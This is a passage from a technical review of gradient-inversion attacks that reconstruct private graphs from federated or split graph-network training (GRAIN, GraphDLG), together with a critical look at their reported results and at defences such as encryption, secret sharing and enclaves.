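There may also be too many candidates to test. Papers in the citation network CiteSeer have 3,703 yes-or-no features, which allow $2^{3703}$ combinations. GRAIN therefore first tests partial vectors with only a few features, discards those that fail, and adds more features to the rest. This never discards a node that would pass the full test, because its partial vectors pass too.

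### When a real node fails the test

A real node can fail if its errors are a linear combination of other nodes' errors. In Kipf and Welling's network, $E=\hat A^\top F$, where $F$ contains the errors after aggregation. If the rows of $F$ are linearly independent and the nodes' inputs are too, node $i$ passes exactly when row $i$ of $\hat A$ is not a linear combination of the other rows. Every node therefore passes if $\hat A$ has full rank.

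Two accounts linked only to each other don't meet this condition, because both of their rows are (0.5, 0.5). The gradient contains only multiples of the sum of their features, so neither account's own record passes unless the two records are alike. The same happens to any two linked nodes that share all their other neighbours, such as members of a tight group of friends.

A graph attention network computes each neighbour's weight from the nodes' vectors, so two nodes with the same neighbours usually have different rows. Drencheva and colleagues found that the errors in such networks almost always have full rank. Even in Kipf and Welling's network, most nodes of a graph usually pass, and the share increases with graph size.

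### Growing neighbourhoods and joining them

Some of the surviving candidates are false, and the server doesn't yet know any edges. GRAIN finds the edges and removes more false candidates by applying the span test again at later layers. This works because a node's embedding after one layer depends only on the node and its neighbours, so the server can compute it from a guessed neighbourhood.

In Drencheva and colleagues' molecule example, each atom's features include its number of bonds, so the server knows how many neighbours it has. For a carbon with three bonds, the attack tries every combination of three surviving atoms as neighbours. For each combination, it computes the carbon's embedding after one layer and tests it against the weight gradient of the next layer. A neighbourhood that includes the false nitrogen will probably fail this test.

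The attack then extends the surviving neighbourhoods to two steps by finding outer atoms that still lack neighbours and joining other surviving neighbourhoods to them wherever the features match. With two graph layers, the final span test uses the gradient of the classifier's first layer. That layer has to process the nodes separately, because if the model sums or averages their embeddings first, the gradient contains only the combined embedding and the test can't confirm individual neighbourhoods.

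Finally, the attack assembles the graph by depth-first search, which follows one series of choices to the end before returning to try another. At each step it picks an atom that lacks neighbours and joins a matching neighbourhood to it. It also tries merging atoms with the same features, since this is how a chain closes into a ring. Once every atom has the right number of neighbours, the attack computes

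$$\Delta=\min_c\,\bigl\|g(\hat{\mathcal G},c)-g\bigr\|,$$

where $g$ is the received gradient and $g(\hat{\mathcal G},c)$ is the gradient that the reconstructed graph would produce with label $c$. If $\Delta$ is zero, the search ends. Otherwise it goes back and tries another combination, and if it finds no exact match, it returns the closest graph.

An exact match is strong evidence that the graph is right, but not proof. Decalin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a side, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. If the features record only the kind of atom and its bonds, each atom in one molecule has a counterpart in the other with the same features and the same kinds of neighbours at every step. A graph convolutional network therefore computes the same embeddings, and so the same gradients, for both.

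### How often GRAIN succeeds

The tests used networks with two graph layers of 300 units and a two-layer classifier. The next table gives the share of graphs that GRAIN recovered exactly. Tox21, ClinTox and BBBP are collections of molecules. For CiteSeer and the social network Pokec, the clients held small pieces of the full graph, and the model predicted the most common class in each piece.

| Data | Task | Kipf–Welling | Graph attention |
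|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | Classify molecules | 68% | 75% |
| Tox21 | Classify atoms, attacker knows the labels | 66% | – |
| ClinTox | Classify molecules | 36% | – |
| BBBP | Classify molecules | 38% | – |
| CiteSeer | Classify pieces of the network | 20% | 61% |
| Pokec | Classify pieces of the network | 15% | 79% |

The abstract gives a success rate of up to 80%, which seems to be the Pokec result for graph attention. The introduction gives 75% for molecules, the best of the four molecule-classification results. Neither figure is typical of Kipf and Welling's network. The gap between that network and graph attention is largest on CiteSeer and Pokec, probably because the rank condition fails in tight groups of nodes, which are more common in social and citation networks than in molecules.

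Two gradient-matching attacks, DLG and TabLeak, a method for tables, recovered at most 2% of the graphs exactly in the main comparison, even when the attacker already had the edges. GRAIN's lead is therefore clear, but the margins of error for its success rates are too narrow. The CiteSeer and Pokec tests used 100 pieces each, so ordinary sampling error for the 79% success rate on Pokec would be about 8 percentage points, but the paper gives a margin of 1.8.

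Success falls quickly as graphs get larger:

| Graphs | Size | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules, Kipf–Welling | Up to 15 atoms | 82% |
| Molecules, Kipf–Welling | 16–25 atoms | 44% |
| Molecules, Kipf–Welling | 26 atoms or more | 5% |
| Pokec, graph attention | 25–30 users | 17 of 20 |
| Pokec, graph attention | 30–40 users | 5 of 20 |
| Pokec, graph attention | 40–50 users | 2 of 20 |
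| Pokec, graph attention | 50–60 users | 3 of 20 |

Drencheva and colleagues attribute the low reconstruction rates for large graphs mainly to a 15-minute limit on assembling each graph. An attacker with more time and faster computers could do better, so these rates don't mean that large graphs are safe.

GRAIN does better on Pokec than on molecules of similar size partly because almost no two users have the same features. The attack can therefore treat nodes with identical features as the same person, which removes most of the possible combinations. On CiteSeer with graph attention, dropping this shortcut reduced exact recovery from 61% to 44%. Leaving the number of neighbours out of the features reduced it to 32%, because the attack then had to try every possible number. Withholding this feature from the model therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it.

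GRAIN's success depends less on the model than on the data. Exact recovery on Tox21 stayed between 62% and 68% when the number of layers or their width changed, and was still 49% for an already trained network. Reducing the width from 300 units to 64 made little difference, but with 32 units, roughly the number of atoms in the larger molecules, GRAIN exactly recovered none of the molecules with at least 26 atoms.

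Drencheva and colleagues' partial score pairs similar nodes in the real and reconstructed graphs and compares either their features or their neighbourhoods. The feature version can mislead. On CiteSeer with Kipf and Welling's network, DLG scored 65.7% on it and GRAIN 62.5%, although DLG scored zero on the version that compares direct neighbourhoods. Three experts in chemistry and graph theory also rated reconstructed molecules on a scale that converts to 0–100. GRAIN averaged 70.6 and DLG 6.5, while the feature version gave them 72.6 and 24.2. The neighbourhood versions were closer to the experts' rating of DLG but still too high.

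### Decoding a pooled embedding

GRAIN needs a list of the possible feature values. *GraphDLG* (Wei, Gong and colleagues, January 2026) does not, but it needs auxiliary graphs. It targets models that classify whole graphs by pooling, or adding up or averaging the embeddings of all nodes. The attacker, like the server, sees a client's gradients and knows the model weights.

The first of the attack's three steps is to divide the classifier's weight gradient by its bias gradient, as in the previous section. If the gradient comes from a single graph, this gives that graph's pooled embedding exactly.

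Next, a decoder turns the pooled embedding into an adjacency matrix. To train the decoder, the attacker runs auxiliary graphs through the model and teaches the decoder to reproduce each graph's edges from its pooled embedding. An additional loss term, called the adapter, brings the average embeddings of the auxiliary and target graphs closer together.

The last step uses the decoded edges to solve for the node features one layer at a time. Let $G_k$ be the weight gradient of graph layer $k$ and $H_{k-1}$ the embeddings that enter it, with $H_0=X$. Wei and colleagues prove that

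$$G_k=H_{k-1}^\top R_k,\qquad R_k=\hat A^\top\left(R_{k+1}W_{k+1}^\top\odot\sigma'_k\right),$$

where $R_k$ contains the errors before aggregation, like $E$ above, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. (At the last graph layer, the error from the pooled classifier replaces $R_{k+1}W_{k+1}^\top$.) The matrix $\sigma'_k$ contains the slopes of the activation function. For ReLU, the slope is 1 where a unit's output is positive and 0 where it is zero. The attacker computes $R_k$ for the last layer, solves for the embeddings that entered it, reads the previous layer's slopes from those embeddings, and continues back to the features.

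The attacker can apply this exact theorem only approximately. Computing the slopes at the last layer requires each node's embedding, but the attacker has only the pooled embedding, so the attack sets all of these slopes to 1. There may also be too few equations, since the tested networks had 16 units per layer and an average MUTAG molecule has about 18 atoms.

### What the feature scores measure

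The next table compares GraphDLG with the best of eight baselines on each measure. Each cell gives the baseline's score, then GraphDLG's. ENZYMES and PROTEINS contain graphs of protein structure, and the other three datasets contain molecules.

| Dataset | Feature error (MSE) | Node types correct | Edge AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.105, 0.084 | 71.4%, 74.4% | 0.532, 0.904 |
| PTC_MR | 0.037, 0.033 | 70.5%, 72.5% | 0.566, 0.889 |
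| AIDS | 0.0238, 0.0225 | 53.8%, 62.2% | 0.553, 0.768 |
| ENZYMES | 0.208, 0.177 | 52.3%, 60.6% | 0.531, 0.662 |
| PROTEINS | 0.219, 0.194 | 49.2%, 62.2% | 0.530, 0.663 |

Wei and colleagues report these results as improvements of over 5.46% in feature error and over 25.04% in edge AUC. The 5.46% is a difference of 0.0013 on AIDS, where guessing zero for every feature would already give an error of 0.027 because there are 37 atom types. The smallest AUC improvement, on ENZYMES, is 24.6% when calculated from the scores, slightly less than claimed.

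The feature results probably reveal little about individual atoms. With pooling, the classifier passes the same error back to every node, and only the ReLU slopes make the errors differ between nodes. When the attack sets the slopes to 1, the rows of $R_k$ become multiples of one another, and the equations determine only a weighted sum of the nodes' embeddings. Many sets of embeddings have this sum. If the solver picks the smallest one, as standard routines do, every node's embedding is a positive multiple of the same vector. The same happens at the previous layer, so every atom gets the same type, whatever edges the decoder found.

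This would explain why the share of correct atom types on MUTAG stayed at exactly 74.35% when Wei and colleagues replaced the auxiliary molecules with random graphs, even though the decoded edges became much worse. Roughly 70% of the atoms in MUTAG are carbon, so an attacker who labelled every atom as carbon would do about as well. Wei and colleagues take the unchanged share as a sign of robustness, but the attack may be recovering something closer to a molecule's average composition than to the features of its atoms. In a graph of people, the attacker would then learn what kind of group it is, but not who has which attribute.

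### Why the edge scores may be too high

The edge scores, which look more impressive, depend on how the datasets number their nodes. Renumbering a graph's nodes doesn't change its pooled embedding, so the decoder can't determine from the embedding which node is number 1 and which is number 2. But the evaluation compares the decoder's adjacency matrix with the real one entry by entry, so the decoder can score well only by learning a numbering convention from the auxiliary graphs. In molecule files, atoms that follow each other along a chain often have consecutive numbers, so predicting edges between consecutively numbered atoms may be enough for a good score.

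Several results fit this explanation:

- A decoder trained on protein structures from ENZYMES reached an AUC of 0.860 on MUTAG molecules, about the same as one trained on the molecules in AIDS (0.859). Chemistry can't explain this, but a shared numbering habit could.
- Edge accuracy on MUTAG was 93.41% for networks with two, three and four layers, and also for layers of 16, 64 and 128 units. These models produce different embeddings, so a decoder that relied on them would be unlikely to get the same score every time.
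- With random auxiliary graphs, which have no numbering convention, the AUC fell from 0.904 to between 0.58 and 0.62.

The claim that random graphs are enough for the attack has little support. With random graphs, edge accuracy fell from 93.41% to 87.73%, which Wei and colleagues describe as a slight drop. But accuracy was 87.73% for all four kinds of random graph, and predicting no edges at all gives about 88% on MUTAG, so the decoder had probably stopped finding edges.

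A fairer test would renumber each molecule at random and find the best match between the nodes before scoring, as GRAIN's partial score does. It would also include a decoder that never sees the client's embedding. Until someone runs this test, we can't infer from the AUC of 0.904 how many edges the gradient leaked.

The adapter helps little in most cases. The AUC rose most on PTC_MR with AIDS as the auxiliary data, from 0.816 to 0.859. On ENZYMES with MUTAG as the auxiliary data, it rose only from 0.6275 to 0.6278. The AUC gain was less than 0.01 in half of the 12 combinations. The adapter also needs pooled embeddings from several of the victim's graphs, so the attacker has to collect gradients for a while before using it.

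The baselines may have done worse than they could because Wei and colleagues limited every attack that relies on repeated optimisation to 100 iterations. GLG's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.55, whereas it recovered edges almost perfectly in the tests by Sinha and colleagues. Pooling may partly explain the difference, since their model gave each node position its own weights in the final layer.

### Pruning and noise

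Wei and colleagues tested GraphDLG against two common changes to what the client sends. One is gradient compression, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. Feature recovery became noticeably worse only when the client zeroed 99% of the entries, and edge recovery hardly changed even then.

The other is random noise, which the client can add to the gradients, to the outputs of the graph layers, or to both at half strength. The table gives the results on MUTAG, and $\sigma$ is the noise strength.

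| Noise | Node types correct | Edge AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 0.904 |
| Gradients, σ = 0.1 | 36.5% | 0.893 |
| Gradients, σ = 0.5 | 20.7% | 0.827 |
| Layer outputs, σ = 0.1 | 74.3% | 0.883 |
| Layer outputs, σ = 0.5 | 74.3% | 0.813 |
| Both, σ = 0.1 | 45.5% | 0.855 |
| Both, σ = 0.5 | 20.8% | 0.834 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that noise on the gradients mainly protects features, noise on the layer outputs mainly protects edges, and combining the two is promising. But with only 20.7% of atom types correct, an attacker would do better to ignore the gradient and guess carbon every time. The remaining AUC of about 0.83 may likewise come mostly from what the decoder learned from other molecules, which noise on the client's messages cannot remove.

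The paper calls these defences differential privacy but gives no $\varepsilon$, so the results don't show what privacy guarantee a client would get. It also doesn't report how accurate the model remains. Without this information, a hospital or drug company couldn't use the table to choose a noise level.

### Larger batches, local steps and summed updates

No published test compares GRAIN and GraphDLG on the same data, as GRAIN isn't among GraphDLG's baselines. GRAIN suits a server that knows the possible feature values. If the attacker doesn't know them, or the target's features are continuous, GraphDLG is more suitable, provided the attacker has similar graphs.

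GRAIN can fail because false candidates pass, real nodes fail the rank condition, or time runs out. The final gradient usually doesn't match when this happens, so the attacker knows that something is wrong. Errors can enter GraphDLG when it decodes the edges and when it approximates the slopes. It has no final check, but an attacker could add one by computing the gradient of the reconstructed graph and comparing it with the observed gradient.

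Both attacks are easiest when the gradient comes from one graph and one training step. Real systems often combine more data in each message, but researchers have tested little of this on graphs:

| What the message combines | GRAIN | GraphDLG |
|---|---|---|
| Several graphs in a batch | Untested; limited by the total number of distinct nodes | Tested with 4, 8 and 16 molecules |
| Several local training steps | Untested; the first span test should still work | Untested; gives an average of changing embeddings |
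| Updates from several clients | Untested; should act like a larger batch | Untested; should act like a larger batch |

**Batch size.** With several graphs in a batch, the span contains the inputs of all their nodes. Once the independent inputs fill all the dimensions, every candidate passes the test, which makes it useless. Petrov and colleagues observed this limit in text. Their attack on the language model GPT-2 recovered 98% of the words from batches of 32 film-review sentences, but only 3% from batches of 64, which often contain more words than the model's 768 dimensions. With batches of 64, the attack still recovered 44% from a larger version of GPT-2 with 1,280 dimensions and 98% from LLaMA-2, which has 4,096. A wider graph network should likewise expose larger batches.

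Atoms with identical features don't add dimensions, so a batch of similar molecules may stay within the limit even if its total number of atoms exceeds it. But GRAIN's final step would have to change, because no single graph can reproduce the gradient of a whole batch. The search would have to find all the graphs together, and it already runs out of time on single graphs with more than 25 atoms.

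For GraphDLG, the division returns a mixture of the batch's pooled embeddings. On MUTAG, the share of correct atom types fell from 74% to between 62% and 68% for batches of 4 to 16 molecules, but the edge AUC stayed at 0.904. The steady AUC is another reason to suspect that the decoder mostly reproduces typical molecules, because a mixture probably can't reveal each molecule's edges as well as that molecule's own embedding does. Wei and colleagues instead take it as evidence of robustness.

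**Local steps.** A client that takes $T$ training steps before it reports gives the server only the starting weights $w_0$ and the final weights $w_T$. With step size $\eta$, the difference is

$$w_0-w_T=\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\ell(w_t).$$

An attack that treats this sum as a single gradient at $w_0$ becomes less accurate as $T$ grows (*A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, 2026).

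The span test at the first layer should be an exception, because the node features stay the same while the weights change, so the sum still has the form $X^\top$ times a matrix of errors. Embeddings at later layers do change, so the tests on neighbourhoods would become approximate. Petrov and colleagues tested the text version with batches of 16 sentences and ten passes over the data in groups of four. It recovered 95% of the words at their standard step size and 84% when the step size was five times as large. To check a finished graph with GRAIN, an attacker would also have to replay the client's local training, which requires knowing or guessing the step size and the number of steps. Drencheva and colleagues leave this case for future work.

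Research on images also suggests that local steps alone offer limited protection. *NL-SME* (2025) reconstructs private images from updates that cover many steps, without replaying the training. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), taking several local steps generally made reconstruction harder, but one attack kept improving as the number of local updates increased.

**Summed updates.** If the server sees only the sum of many clients' gradients, as it would with secure aggregation, both attacks should be affected much as they are by a larger batch. Twenty clients with one 15-atom molecule each would have 300 atoms in total, which equals the number of units per layer in GRAIN's test network. Five clients would have only 75, so the span tests at the wider layers might still work, but the server wouldn't know which client each molecule belonged to.

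Li and colleagues report that reconstructions of Cora became less accurate as the number of clients rose from three to ten, with edge AUC falling from 0.765 to 0.696. But their attacker intercepts each client's gradient separately, so this result doesn't show how well summing gradients protects clients. Testing that would require running GRAIN on sums from different numbers of clients and recording when it stops recovering their graphs.

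## Choosing what to send and hiding it from those who process it

A party can limit these attacks by sending less, or by sending the same numbers encrypted so that the party processing them can't read them. Sending less may reduce accuracy, but it limits what anyone can ever learn from the message. Encryption takes more time and bandwidth, and it protects the numbers only until someone decrypts them.

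### Sums with a minimum group size

A client that sends neighbour sums instead of separate vectors should refuse to send a sum over fewer than a minimum number of people, say five. It also has to check for overlaps using the matrix $B$ from earlier, whose rows record which people each sum includes. If removing person $j$'s column lowers the rank of $B$, the receiver can compute $j$'s features exactly. For sums over {a, b, c} and {b, c}, $B$ has rank 2. Without a's column, both rows are (1, 1), so the rank falls to 1 and a is exposed. Removing b's or c's column leaves the rank at 2, so this calculation doesn't expose them.

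The rows should include every sum that the receiver, or any party it might collude with, has received so far. If the receiver already knows someone's features, the sender should delete that person's column before running the test.

When several clients contribute to a sum, each can run the test on its own people without seeing the others' edges, by assuming the receiver already knows what the other clients contributed. If the receiver couldn't isolate a person with that knowledge, it can't do so without it. The test covers only exact recovery of features that can take any numeric value, so counts and yes-or-no features need the extra care described earlier.

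When someone fails the test, the sender has to leave out an edge or a whole sum. Yao, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *FedGCN*, suggest dropping a lone outside neighbour or adding noise, and expect little effect on the model because it loses only one node. That expectation is reasonable if lone neighbours are rare. If most boundary nodes have only one outside neighbour, as may be true in *DG-CoLearn*, dropping those neighbours would remove most cross-client edges. This might not matter much in a graph with few such edges, but in other graphs it can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in the FedGAT experiments on Cora.

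### Exchanging once

Clients don't have to exchange anything in every round. *DG-CoLearn* compares four schedules for sending the corrections that account for outside neighbours. An epoch here is one pass over a client's own data, and a round ends when the server averages the models. Each cell gives the F1 score, then the total communication time in seconds.

| When clients exchange | DBLP5 | DBLP3 | Reddit |
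|---|---|---|---|
| Every round, after the first epoch | 0.722, 4.50 | 0.656, 1.49 | 0.265, 221 |
| Every round, after the last epoch | 0.727, 4.52 | 0.660, 1.50 | 0.270, 222 |
| First round only, after the last epoch | 0.727, 0.43 | 0.662, 0.14 | 0.278, 23 |
| Middle round only, after the last epoch | 0.717, 0.44 | 0.660, 0.14 | 0.275, 22 |

A single exchange in the first round scored as well as any other schedule and took about a tenth of the time. The scores are averages of three runs with no reported spread, so the exact ranking could be due to chance, but there is no evidence in the table that repeated exchange is worth the extra time.

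The gain in privacy is smaller than the gain in speed. The first-layer correction is a sum of raw features that don't change between rounds, so sending it ten times reveals no more than sending it once. A client that gets only one exchange misses the repeated second-layer corrections, which change with the weights. Without them, embeddings are harder to invert, but a lone neighbour's record is still not protected.

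FedGCN exchanges neighbour data only once, before training starts. In the one-hop version, each client receives neighbour sums for its own nodes. In the two-hop version, it also receives the sums for those nodes' neighbours at other clients, which is all a two-layer network needs. Yao and colleagues counted the training rounds until validation accuracy came within 0.01 of its final value. With Cora's nodes spread randomly over seven clients, this took 235 rounds without any exchange, 40 with one-hop sums and 32 with two-hop sums. When each client held nodes of only one class, the figures were 87, 62 and 77. Few edges cross between clients in that case, so a system that sends nothing loses much less.

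Two-hop sums also expose people with whom the client has no direct link. In the banking example, bank A would receive a sum around account 3 as well as one around its own account 2. If these were plain sums, bank A could subtract the records it knows to get the total for account 3's other partners. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, the one-hop and two-hop versions were both nearly as accurate as central training, so one-hop sums are the better default.

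Any exchange can also make cross-client edges easier to find. *DG-CoLearn* tested how well the trained model could tell these edges from an equal number of unlinked pairs. On a network of Bitcoin traders, the mean average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, was 0.854 without exchange and 1.000 with it. The server had used those same edges to compute the corrections, though the paper presents the increase as better prediction. If the tested embeddings include the corrections, as they seem to, two clients could identify the edges between their nodes by comparing embeddings.

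### Dividing the graph so that fewer edges cross

If one party holds the whole graph and decides which client gets which nodes, it can reduce the number of messages by keeping linked nodes together. Banks can't do this because they can't swap customers. The partitioning method in *DG-CoLearn* grows one region from each of several distant starting nodes. It gives a contested node to the region that contains most of its neighbours, then moves some boundary nodes to balance the regions' sizes and labels.

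The order of these goals makes a large difference. A version that balanced sizes first cut up to 7.75 times as many edges and took up to 5.1 times as long to exchange embeddings. Cutting fewer edges didn't reduce accuracy in these tests. Compared with Metis, a widely used partitioning program, the method raised F1 from 0.713 to 0.727 on DBLP5 and from 0.597 to 0.662 on DBLP3. On a larger Reddit network, it cut 2.7% of edges, compared with 11.7% for an earlier federated system. The paper reports a 12% improvement in F1 there, from 0.093 to 0.104, but the spread of each score is around 0.05, so the difference could easily be chance.

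When partitioning puts both ends of an edge on one client, that client holds the edge and the raw records of both people. Partitioning therefore protects people only from the clients that don't hold their data. It suits a company that spreads its own graph over several contractors' computers, if the company trusts each contractor with its part of the graph.

### Moving the cut and narrowing the embeddings

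In split learning, the designer can choose how many layers the client runs. Adding graph layers on the client's side doesn't reliably hide the edges, as the attacks on trained networks showed.

A deeper cut may protect features better, though the evidence comes from images. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) tested one attack at two depths and found that the shallower cut leaked more. A deeper cut also gives the client more work. In the paper's larger image model, it increased the first part of the model, which the client runs, from 9,536 to 83,520 parameters. Accuracy hardly changed when the clients shared these layers (86.9% and 87.2%), but it fell from 81.3% to 78.3% when each client trained its own.

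LightSplit itself makes the embeddings narrower. Before training, the system draws a random matrix $R$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, where the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The client then sends

$$\tilde z=R^\top z$$

instead of its embedding $z$, and the server maps the $k$ numbers back to $d$ so that the rest of the model can use them. With $d=4{,}096$ and $k=128$, the client never sends the part of the embedding that lies outside the 128 chosen directions. LightSplit can also add a penalty during training that pulls the embeddings of each class towards their average.

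The table shows how similar the images reconstructed by a strong attack were to the originals, where 1 means identical. None of these results use the penalty. The trained compressor is a small network that learns what to keep.

| Numbers sent | LightSplit | Trained compressor |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One in 8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| One in 16 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| One in 32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

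Width alone clearly doesn't determine how much leaks, since the trained compressor sends about as few numbers and leaks much more. At 32-fold compression, accuracy fell by 11.7% to 13.7% on CIFAR-100, the hardest dataset, contrary to the abstract's claim that LightSplit keeps over 95% of the original accuracy at up to that level of compression. Cihangiroglu and colleagues don't offer a formal privacy guarantee.

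The method would probably protect a graph's edges less well. It relies on random projections roughly preserving the distances between vectors, and an attacker who looks for similar embeddings needs those same distances. Projecting to 128 numbers typically shifts the cosine between two perpendicular vectors by only about 0.09. This shift is well below the gap between linked and unlinked pairs in the path of four people, so the attacker could usually still tell them apart.

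The penalty might hide individual edges within a class, much as a dense community does. But it would also make nodes with the same label easy to group, even for a server without the labels. In a network with homophily, those groups are a clue to the edges. Someone would have to test both effects on graphs before using LightSplit to protect relationships.

### Replacing the shared neighbour generator

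In FedDEP, the method from *Deep Efficient Private Neighbor Generation for Subgraph Federated Learning*, clients jointly train generators that produce embeddings of missing neighbours instead of their raw features. Each client clusters its nodes' embeddings and shares a representative vector for each cluster, which the other clients train their generators to match. This removes the gradient from which client A could read client B's closest matching record.

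FedDEP also samples neighbours at random when it computes embeddings, and derives an edge-level privacy guarantee from this randomness without adding noise. Such a guarantee doesn't cover node features. If an unusual person is alone in a cluster, the cluster's representative vector is that person's embedding, so clusters need a minimum size for the same reason that neighbour sums do.

Larger clusters make the training targets less specific, which could cancel the small gain in accuracy that generators brought in FedSage+'s tests.

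### Adding numbers that the server can't read

Suppose bank A contributes 4 to a neighbour sum and bank B contributes 3, and neither wants the server to see its number. With additively homomorphic encryption, the server can add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the Paillier scheme, for instance, the encryption of a number $m$ is

$$E(m)=(1+n)^m\,r^n \bmod n^2,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes and $r$ is a new random number for each message. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the exponents, so $E(4)\cdot E(3)$ is an encryption of 7.

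With the toy value $n=15$ and the random numbers 2 and 7, the banks send 173 and 28. The server multiplies them, divides by 225 and keeps the remainder, 119. Someone who knows that 15 is 3 times 5 can decrypt 119 and get 7. Real systems use values of $n$ with hundreds of digits, so the server can't find the primes.

Secure aggregation can achieve something similar with random masks. The banks agree on a secret random number, say 10. Bank A sends 14, bank B sends −7, and the server adds them to get 7. In practice, the banks pick the mask from a large range and do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so each masked value looks random. With more clients, every pair can share a mask. If a client drops out before sending, its masks don't cancel, so a practical protocol needs a way to recover.

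Masks and homomorphic encryption differ mainly in who learns the sum. With masks, the server learns it, which suits weight gradients because the server has to update the model. With homomorphic encryption, only those with the decryption key can read the sum. This suits neighbour sums, which the server only has to pass on.

Neither method limits what recipients can infer from the result. If only two banks took part, bank A could subtract its own 4 from the total of 7 and learn bank B's number. Two clients that receive the average of their weight updates can recover each other's update in the same way and then run a gradient attack on it. Having more clients prevents this unless all but one collude.

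### What encrypted neighbour sums cost

FedGCN uses homomorphic encryption for both the neighbour sums and the model updates. The clients agree on one key pair, each encrypts its contribution, the server adds the encrypted contributions, and the clients decrypt the result. The server never sees a readable feature vector or weight gradient, so it can't run the attacks from the previous two sections by itself.

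Because the clients share a key, any client that obtains another's encrypted contribution can decrypt it. The design therefore depends on the server not forwarding these messages. Threshold encryption would split the key among the clients, so several of them would have to cooperate to decrypt anything.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead of encryption in *FedGraph*, a software library for this kind of training. The table gives their results for FedGCN over 100 rounds, using the encryption setting with the lowest overhead for each dataset. Each cell gives the figure without encryption, then with it.

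| Dataset | Total traffic | Total time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59 MB, 3,279 MB | 13 s, 56 s | 78.3%, 77.9% |
| Citeseer | 188 MB, 5,791 MB | 20 s, 113 s | 65.8%, 66.0% |
| PubMed | 150 MB, 3,613 MB | 26 s, 93 s | 77.4%, 75.7% |

Encryption multiplied the traffic by 24 to 55 and the time by roughly 4 to 6. Accuracy changed little because the encryption introduces only small rounding errors. However, accuracy dropped sharply when the encryption parameters were too small for the data.

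The paper that introduced FedGCN reports a smaller increase in traffic from encrypting the neighbour sums, to 20 times the unencrypted amount, or twice with a technique that packs several values into one integer. The packing is for yes-or-no features, so it wouldn't help with deposits or incomes. In a separate FedGraph test on Cora, encryption increased the exchange before training from 57 MB to 1,209 MB, or 21 times, which is close to the FedGCN paper's figure without packing.

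These are small networks. A payment network of 500,000 accounts with 50 features each has more than six times as many feature values as Cora. If traffic grew in proportion, a single encrypted exchange would transfer about 8 GB. Banks could manage that once, but probably not in every round.

FedGraph can encrypt and send less data by projecting the features onto fewer random directions first, much as LightSplit does with embeddings. On Cora, going from 1,433 numbers per paper to 100 cut the features' size by 93%, and accuracy remained stable. This shrinks only the exchange before training, not the encrypted model updates. Yao and colleagues suggest also encrypting the projection matrix so that clients can't use it to reconstruct each other's features. But if all clients share one key, as in FedGCN, they can decrypt the matrix too.

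### Splitting the data among three servers

Homomorphic addition is enough for sums, but training a whole network on hidden data also requires multiplication and functions such as ReLU. *SecGNN* (Wang, Zheng and Jia, 2022) does such training with secret sharing. The owner of a graph splits every number $x$ into a random number $r$ and the difference $x-r$, again with modular arithmetic, and sends one part to each of two servers. Neither server can learn anything about $x$ from its part alone. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its own parts of them.

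For multiplication they need a third server, which gives them shares of two random numbers $u$ and $v$ and of their product $w=uv$. To multiply $x$ and $y$, the first two servers reveal only $e=x-u$ and $f=y-v$ to each other. They then compute shares of

$$xy=ef+fu+ev+w.$$

If $x=4$, $y=3$, $u=6$ and $v=1$, then $e=-2$, $f=2$ and $w=6$, and the formula gives $-4+12-2+6=12$. The random numbers hide $x$ and $y$, although both servers see $e$ and $f$.

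SecGNN hides the edges as well. The owner lists each node's neighbours and pads every list with dummy neighbours to the length of the longest, which hides from the servers how many neighbours each node has. The dummies have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the result. To look up a neighbour's features, the servers shift the hidden list by secret amounts so that no server learns which entry they read.

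Padding adds many dummy entries if the graph has hubs. The best-connected paper in Cora has 169 neighbours while the average paper has about four, so padding every list to 169 entries makes around 98% of the entries dummies. In a payment network where one account has 10,000 partners, every account would need 10,000 entries unless the owner limited the number of neighbours.

| Dataset | Training time | Training traffic | Time to classify one node | Accuracy |
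|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 44 min | 3.6 GB | 25 s | 78.0% |
| Citeseer | 94 min | 9.1 GB | 50 s | 68.3% |
| PubMed | 31 min | 5.1 GB | 70 s | 78.6% |

The accuracies match those of the same model without protection. Preparing the random numbers in advance adds another 5 to 14 GB of traffic for training. Classifying many nodes together takes less work per node, because the servers have to process the whole graph even to classify one. Wang and colleagues ran everything on one workstation and assumed a fast local network with a delay of 0.22 milliseconds. Servers run by three separate cloud companies would have longer delays between them, which would slow the protocol. These figures are for an early system and may not reflect the current overhead of secret sharing.

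The protection fails if servers collude. The two that hold the shares can combine them and read everything. The third server knows $u$, so if either of the others gives it $x-u$, it can recover $x$.

SecGNN is designed for one owner who has the whole graph. Several banks could each share their own part in the same format if they agreed on common account numbers, but Wang and colleagues don't test this. Whoever receives the predictions can still analyse them, because they arrive in readable form.

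### Keeping the edges in an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of memory that even the computer's operating system can't read. Enclaves can be small. The type that Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph in the Vault*, used had 96 MB available, less than a complete graph model needed in their tests. Their system, GNNVault, therefore puts only the edges and a small part of the model inside. The company that supplies the model prepares it as follows:

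1. It builds a substitute graph by linking each node to the two nodes with the most similar features.
2. It trains an ordinary graph convolutional network on this graph, to run outside the enclave.
3. It freezes that network and trains a smaller one, which uses the real edges to correct the first network's embeddings.
4. It installs the smaller network and the real edges in the enclave. Embeddings only go in, and only the predicted class comes out.

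The aim is to protect the edges from the person who controls the device. For example, a shop might install a recommendation model on customers' computers and want to hide which products it has found to be related. The next table gives the accuracy in percent. The enclave receives the embeddings from every layer of the outer network in one design, and only those from the last layer in the other.

| Dataset | Unprotected model | Outer network alone | Enclave gets every layer | Enclave gets last layer |
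|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4 | 60.2 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| Citeseer | 65.2 | 60.3 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| PubMed | 77.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
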